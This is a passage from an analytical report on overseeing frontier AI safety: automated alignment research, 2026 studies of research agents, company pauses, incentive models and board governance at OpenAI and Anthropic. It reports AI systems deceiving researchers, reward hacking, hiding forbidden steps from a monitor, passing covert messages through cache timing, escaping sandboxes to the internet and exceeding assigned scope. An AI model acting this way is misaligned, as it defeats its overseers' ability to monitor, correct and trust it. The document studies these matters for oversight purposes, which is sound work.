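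The company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But it would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

The paper considers two main remedies. The first is to train agents on tasks people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. A company might train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. But the existing tests may measure honesty badly, and the company has no direct way to find out whether the skill carried over.

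The second remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people check work that is too hard to check alone. People might divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones, or listen to two AI systems argue about where a study is weak. Some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and there is no good existing method for combining uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest choosing and training reviewers more carefully and designing clearer interfaces, but doubt that this would be enough.

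### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research quite well. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they check whether a number has improved. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. For conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and his main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

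On this account, much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also made it misaligned in other ways. People may disagree about why, but each explanation makes predictions that others can test. Carlsmith thinks experimenters in this field have unusual advantages, because they can examine and alter a model's internals and run tests at computer speed.

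He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, and then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists who know little string theory to try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If some method of scalable oversight lets the physicists succeed, that is evidence that it helps people judge work beyond their expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them.

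These experiments would be useful to overseers, since executives and officials often have to judge work outside their expertise, like the physicist who does not know string theory. But success there might not carry over to alignment, because string theorists can check the physicists' result, while nobody can check the answer to an unresolved question about a new model's aims. Carlsmith says such experiments are harder to run in conceptual fields because experts there agree less about what is true or good.

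Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. He accepts that the case for trusting an AI researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate assessment of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that combining the evidence is difficult enough to make the plan fail. Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to automate experiments soon, but a much weaker reason for an overseer to accept the overall assessment drawn from them.

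Scheming would make alignment research done by AI systems harder to judge. An AI system trying to mislead its overseers could do good work where they can check it and poor work elsewhere, or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith says people would then need much stricter standards of evaluation. He lists failure to prevent or manage scheming among the main ways the plan could go wrong.

### Grading how an AI system changes its mind

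Clymer responds to an objection he attributes to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of companies' alignment plans. The objection is that people who don't know how to do the research will train AI systems to repeat their mistakes in a convincing form. People can still grade the work, but that may not help much. In 2021, alignment researchers could not tell whether Yudkowsky or fellow researcher Paul Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would advance. Research done by AI systems might leave an overseer just as unsure.

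Clymer proposes grading how an agent improves its beliefs. Graders can do this without knowing the right answer at the start, as long as they can recognise when the agent takes a sensible step, such as running an experiment that could prove it wrong. As a baseline, developers could train agents to imitate the reasoning of the most reasonable people from across the ideological range. They could test the method by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking how much of the next five years' alignment research the agents rediscover.

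This could help an executive who can recognise careful reasoning but doesn't know the field. But Clymer admits that agents might by default learn to tell graders what the graders want to hear. His proposal also fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start, for example if they only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Commenters on the post replied that Clymer had misunderstood what critics mean by sloppy research, which is work that is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work. One expected agents trained this way to produce reasoning that looks careful, which graders would still need time and expertise to rank. Clymer answered that agents that really try to improve their work will find subtle flaws to the extent that people can identify such flaws. This concedes a lot, because the objection was about flaws that people can't identify. With his method, an overseer needs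 to know less about the subject but still has to tell real care from a good imitation.

Another commenter distinguished using AI systems to speed up safety research from deferring to their conclusions. The commenter guessed that agents that could do week-long tasks but had no interesting ideas might make some safety work five to ten times faster. A company could benefit a good deal from this speedup without letting an agent decide whether a model is safe.

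### Two tests of the same model

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on research work. The model did well when the researchers could score its work automatically and badly when experts had to judge it.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, asked AI agents to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with harmful requests. For each failure, the researchers chose one of five small models for the agents to retrain. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions.

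The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent on a benchmark, for example, closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

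The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of the automated audits, which simulated situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well the method works.

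In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had not yet put through most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that kind of audit, so an independent test might have shown a larger gap.

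An executive with no background in alignment could understand most of these results. The difficult judgement came earlier, when people chose the benchmarks, and that choice affected the outcome. When the agents worked to improve results on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. An overseer who had approved that single benchmark might have mistaken its rising score for a solution.

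The study also tested whether the researchers could catch cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden step from the system that approved its code. The reported results include none of the flagged attempts. But the monitor may not have caught all the cheating. Opus 4.8 itself approved the code and confirmed the flagged cases, so it may have missed tricks that another model would notice. The monitor also read the agents' chains of thought, so it would probably catch less in a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less.

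Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no such score. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave them to agents running Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed too much for a model trained on tables to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

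The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One grader objected that the other agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying only a few without success. A safety team could make the same mistake by concluding that a model isn't deceptive because its detector found no deception.

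The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults the experts later found. However, it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. AI review could therefore help an overseer, though someone would still have to decide which criticisms matter. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the stricter system can recognise good work, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything.

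The study shows that experts can recognise poor AI research, at least when they have spent months on the same question. The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the papers unambiguously poor. The study doesn't show whether the same experts would catch a subtle error in a good paper, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues.

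This kind of grading also takes days per paper. At two working days each, one expert would need more than fourteen years to review all 1,601 methods from the Anthropic study. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, but more capable models have come out since, so the agents' failure may not last. If better agents start to write convincing papers, experts will have to review more papers and read them more closely.

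### Is a company or an institute the better judge?

A company is better placed to judge a result when doing so requires knowing how it came about, because the company holds the model, the training data and the record of failed attempts. An outsider who saw only the best method from the Anthropic study would not know that the agents had tried about 150 others. Carlsmith suggests judging AI researchers by how they work, such as by studying their behaviour in many situations and examining their internals, which also requires this kind of access. The experiment with Sonnet required access to an unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

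But a company also has a model to sell, and that interest can influence fuzzy judgements even if nobody falsifies anything. Leaders can ask for another study when the first is worrying and stop when one is reassuring. They may do this in good faith, and automated research makes another study easy to run.

A government institute has less to gain from a favourable answer. UK AISI staff wrote the sceptical paper on automated alignment, and two other researchers at the institute helped set up the personas test and review the result, so the institute has people who can follow the work closely. But an institute that can't see the failed attempts may miss the selection that made the evidence look good. If it checks the company's research with the company's own model, it may repeat that model's errors. Another developer's model would help, though models from different companies may still make some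 of the same mistakes. An institute may also be too strict, because it loses little when a safe product is delayed.

When research can be scored, it makes sense for the company to run the study and an institute to keep some of the tests secret. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark to check their agents, and an institute could use one to check a company. For the overall safety assessment, an institute with full access to the company's records looks better placed than the company's leaders. Much of that work is looking for shared assumptions and asking what would follow if they were false, and the company's own researchers probably hold some of those assumptions. Without the records, an institute could do little more than check the company's calculations.

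Two proposals from Bowkis and colleagues could help measure how well either overseer judges alignment research. One is to have a team hide errors in a collection of research papers and see how many another team finds with AI help. The other is to ask non-experts to assess work that a specialist can grade, and see which methods improve their judgement. Company executives and government officials could both take such tests.

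## How company leaders fund, direct and act on safety research

Even a correct judgement about an alignment result has no effect until someone pays for the next study, retrains the model or holds back a release. Executives at frontier companies make these decisions and often keep their reasons private. They explained more of their reasons than usual in 2026, largely because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

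### Computing power and staff

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

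Jeremy Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that OpenAI's safety team never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. His unnamed sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share. The promise was weaker than it sounded because it covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power then grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2 percent of the new total. Outsiders had no records to check, so they learned about the shortfall only after the team had collapsed.

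Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was increasing the computing power it devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This figure matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence, because monitoring is an ongoing safeguard, and the computing power it uses can rise without alignment researchers getting any more.

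Company leaders can reassign staff quickly, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

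An official with no authority over the company's staff could not have arranged this effort. It happened months before Anthropic disclosed any break-ins by its models, so public embarrassment does not explain it. But the leaders, who had plenty of engineers and the power to move them, misjudged where the danger was. The effort largely overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran for Anthropic, and the break-ins it disclosed in July happened during such evaluations.

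### Which questions companies study

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed companies' choice of topics in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. It sorted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback and working out what the internal parts of a network do were the most common topics. The survey found few or no papers on three others:

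- model organisms, or deliberately misaligned models
- multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems whose safety follows from how they are made

According to the survey, companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study these topics, so progress might be slow without governments, universities or charities. Better human feedback makes a product more useful straight away, while a frightening model organism might encourage lawmakers to regulate. If researchers struggled to make a model misaligned, though, the case for regulation would weaken. The survey also counted no papers on AI control, which means preventing harm even if a model is misaligned.

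Companies have since studied two of the neglected topics. In 2026, Anthropic built a model organism by training a model on 80 flawed reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks. Models had cheated in these environments during real training, or reviewers had found ways to cheat in them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company concluded that a lot of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task) in training can make a model willing to do harm to succeed.

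OpenAI began working on a problem involving multiple agents after its agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environments. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

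The survey's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about these topics, though its explanation may still be right. Both companies published this work after their own models had caused trouble, which gave them a commercial reason for it. Companies may take longer to study harms that fall mostly on other people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found little work on misinformation or on persuasive and addictive features. Fixing an addictive feature could reduce how much people use a product, and so reduce the company's revenue.

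Leaders also decide what their companies disclose, and this affects research elsewhere. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents it reported on 30 July. Anthropic then used details of the attack in its simulations.

### When leaders stopped work

Stopping a training run or a release usually costs a company more than publishing a paper does. The table lists the main cases from 2026 and relies mostly on the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

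| When | What leaders stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run for Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Flaws were appearing faster than staff could fix them | About a month |
| July and August | OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
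| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | The same two developments | Longer than the two-week pause |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by Claude models during evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI halted training of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | 11 days |
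| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Most of the pauses from July onwards came after a model had reached systems it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic's two earlier decisions had other causes. In February, its staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. They returned to a version that had not yet learned these habits. In April, they were creating environments faster than they could check them, and had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the April freeze, they flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

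These examples show the advantage company leaders have. An outside overseer would probably not have seen the odd notes in the code, and removing a bad habit was well worth three days of training. But the checks had gaps. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use too long. After the July disclosures, it also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

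OpenAI's explanations of its summer pause are not fully consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in its own posts, OpenAI names the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and says that immediately afterwards it stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The other development was evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Fortune also reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so the pause partly fulfilled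 an existing commitment.

OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but did not give a figure. It gave priority to safety and alignment projects when it moved work to the more secure environments. During the pause, it continued smaller training runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model exploited a configuration error and, despite the summer's repairs, escaped the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for training. OpenAI stopped training again and had its own agents attack the containment. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws,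 found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit evaluator, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether an 11-day pause was long enough, because the company sets both the conditions for restarting and the tests for whether it has met them.

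OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its leaders will give up a product without an outside disaster forcing them to. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI told reporters, more mildly, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

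Abandoning the flagship probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, had launched two other models the week before, and had a replacement ready within two months. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and few businesses want an agent that uses applications without permission. OpenAI did release Astra despite its less readable reasoning, which had not visibly harmed anyone.

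### Promises to pause

Leaders can also commit to a pause before they know what they would lose by pausing. Anthropic once promised in its safety framework to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

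Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most capable models. Whether a pause increases the risk depends on what rivals would do. Suppose a careful company's model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, and if the company holds it back, a careless rival fills the gap with a model that carries a 3 percent chance. The pause would then triple the risk. But if the rival would have released its model anyway, the pause lowers the total risk because only one dangerous model is released instead of two. The argument also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, which every company can believe about itself.

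Anthropic paused some of its work that summer despite the new policy. In mid-August it maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed in a post that it had halted evaluations and some training environments after the break-ins, according to Reuters and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic now argues that companies should slow down together under an arrangement that outsiders can verify. This is consistent with its reasons for dropping the old promise, but until such an arrangement exists, its leaders decide whether to pause.

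OpenAI has moved towards firmer rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the shelving of GPT-6.1 became known, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" check these decisions. Such rules make it harder to ignore a warning under pressure, but the people they restrain can still rewrite them. Anthropic's February decision shows that leaders do this when they think a rule has become too burdensome.

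### Why a sensible company may take too much risk

A company can harm society even if no one in charge is careless or dishonest. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion and society as a whole $1 trillion. Delaying the release would remove the risk but cost the company $1 billion, which is also the total cost of the delay to society.

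If the company goes ahead, its expected loss is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion, which is much less than the $1 billion cost of delay. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is ten times the cost of delay. A delay therefore benefits the company only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, but it benefits society at any chance above 0.1 percent. When the chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent, leaders who act in their shareholders' interest will release models that society would be better off delaying.

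More safety research does not necessarily help society. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a model starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The company expects to lose $2 billion by releasing it, so it delays. Its alignment team then cuts the chance to 5 percent. The company's expected loss from release falls to $0.5 billion, so it releases the model, and society's expected loss rises from the $1 billion cost of delay to $50 billion. Guest and colleagues suggest letting regulators block releases that carry more risk than society will accept.

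Liability could also change the company's decision. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, a delay would be worth its cost to the company only if the disaster would cost it at least $100 billion. It already stands to lose $10 billion, so courts would have to add $90 billion, which is less than a tenth of society's $1 trillion loss. But if victims could prove their case in only one disaster out of four, the award would have to be $360 billion to have the same effect. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and courts might not survive the worst disasters.

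Shareholders may have more at stake than the example assumes. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that wiped out a company worth that much would cost shareholders an expected $12.5 billion, so even selfish shareholders would want to wait. The $10 billion figure fits a disaster that the company survives, such as an attack on other firms after which it loses some customers and pays a large settlement.

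Reputation affects both the cost of going ahead and the cost of delaying. Customers may leave a company whose model causes harm, and a company that looks responsible may lose less by delaying. But the public mostly sees incidents, and rarely hears about warnings that leaders ignored without consequences. An incident can also change the leaders' own estimate of the danger. If the Hugging Face attack had raised the chance of disaster in the example from 1 to 15 percent, the company's expected loss from going ahead would have risen to $1.5 billion, and a pause would have made commercial sense. This may partly explain why so many of the 2026 pauses came after incidents.

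But competition discourages delay. If a delay would permanently lose customers to a rival and cost the company $5 billion, going ahead would be in its interest unless the chance of disaster was above 50 percent. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. OpenAI later postponed its offering to 2027, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

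Leaders' own convictions might matter more than any of this. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the example, a leader would delay if he valued each dollar lost by other people at about nine cents of the company's money. People who think they might cause a catastrophe could easily care that much. Sceptics reply that signing a statement takes little effort, and that companies sideline staff whose worries get in the way of business.

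Good intentions also don't help if the estimate of danger is wrong. Suppose a leader counts everybody's losses in full but believes the chance of disaster is 0.05 percent when it is really 1 percent. He expects releasing the model to cost society $0.5 billion and delaying it to cost $1 billion, so he releases it. The estimate comes from his own company's safety research, and he has many reasons to want it to be low. Even a company that paused whenever its estimate rose would still depend on the people who produce that estimate.

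### Research paid for by an interested party

Medicine has much more evidence than AI on what happens when a company pays for research into its own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was done for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence.

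The sponsored studies found that the treatment worked 1.27 times as often as independent studies did, and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the independent studies found that a treatment worked and half reached favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67 percent. For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but only a few papers had examined these, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.64 and 2.93.

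On the usual checks of quality, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The rest of the difference may come from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also sponsor studies of treatments that are more likely to work, so the review does not prove that sponsorship causes favourable results.

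The comparison with AI is strongest for these choices. An AI company picks the tests for its own model, decides when to stop testing and writes the conclusions. Executives who read only the final assessment would be no more likely to notice biased choices than a doctor who reads only a paper's conclusion.

Bias could be larger and harder to detect in AI research than in drug research. Drug companies usually have to show regulators detailed trial results before they can sell a product, and doctors elsewhere can test an approved drug themselves, but few outsiders can repeat an experiment on an unreleased AI model. On the other hand, much alignment research looks for faults, and a team can build its reputation by finding one. OpenAI published evidence that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic disclosed that its own reviewers had let flawed environments through, although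 both disclosures made the companies look worse, at least in the short run.

The figures from medicine give a reason to expect some bias in companies' favour in their own safety research, even when the work is technically good and the researchers are honest. The figures should not be applied directly to AI, because nobody has compared company and independent safety studies of the same frontier models on a similar scale. The bias is probably smallest in research on general questions, such as why models learn to cheat, and largest in the assessment a company writes just before a release, when a favourable result is most valuable to it.

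## Boards, internal audit and staff as checks on company leaders

A researcher who thinks a pre-release assessment is too favourable can argue with the people who wrote it, but those people usually answer to the executives who want to release the model. To stop a release the chief executive wants, the researcher has to go to someone with power over the chief executive, which means the board of directors or a body that acts through it.

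### From a researcher to the board

If the hypothetical team whose model no longer explains its actions in its written reasoning worked at a company organised like OpenAI, the researcher would tell a manager. The finding would then have to pass through the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders to reach the board's safety committee.

A warning can stop at any of these points without anyone acting in bad faith. The researcher may not be sure enough to speak up, the manager may blame a quirk of the test, and an executive may reduce ten pages of worrying evidence to one line in a board paper. Suppose a serious warning has to get past five people or groups, and each does the right thing 80 percent of the time. The board would act on only 33 percent of serious warnings. A separate route to the board that worked half the time would raise this to 66 percent, if the two routes failed for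 unrelated reasons. But a researcher afraid of losing their job may use neither route.

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, warnings seem not to have got past the lower levels of the company. Not For Private Gain, which campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, compiled a timeline from the company's disclosures. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were sending each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed within a week.

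Outsiders don't know whether the board's safety committee had heard about any of this. If it hadn't, its power to intervene made no difference, because the staff who advised against stopping the evaluation had in effect made the decision.

Reorganisations can also leave staff unsure whom to warn. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

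### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). A complaint about Altman's decisions would therefore have gone to a committee he helped lead. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

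The committee now sits outside the business it oversees, as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls that business. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain describes the committee as having an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. Kolter has no seat on the corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune.

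In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback.

This is good evidence that the committee has some effect, but it's hard to say how much, because the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

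Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He should be much harder to mislead than most directors about results that can't be judged by a score. He also remained an adviser at the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, but was to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, so the government could make less use of his expertise.

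The committee still has weaknesses that one expert can't fix. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the corporation. When the campaign wrote, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement. Two other recent appointees sit on both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

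OpenAI has also not said publicly what counts as a safety and security decision. Releasing a model surely counts, but choosing an architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read might be treated as an ordinary research decision. The committee would then have no say until the model was nearly finished and rejecting it had become very expensive.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives outsiders power over who sits on its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, formed in 2023, has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special Class T share, which originally let them elect a gradually growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and they advise its board and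 leadership. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust had the power to appoint four of seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so its directors would have to do that. That makes the fourth seat, which gives them a majority, very important, but the trust does not fully control it. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control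 that committee.

Suppose the trustees want to replace Amodei because he insists on releasing a model they consider dangerous, and the founders support him. If the board decides by simple majority, the trustees need four votes but can choose only three directors. If the seventh seat is empty, the nominating committee can reject their candidate. If a director who sides with Amodei holds it, the committee can stop the trust from removing that director. The trust can replace Amodei only if the seventh director, whom both sides had to accept, agrees with it.

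Public companies normally need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, and that it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

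The founders and other shareholders can also abolish the trust if all seven co-founders agree and the proposal wins a majority vote among voting shareholders (HeadTopics, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that in a dispute over safety, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights".

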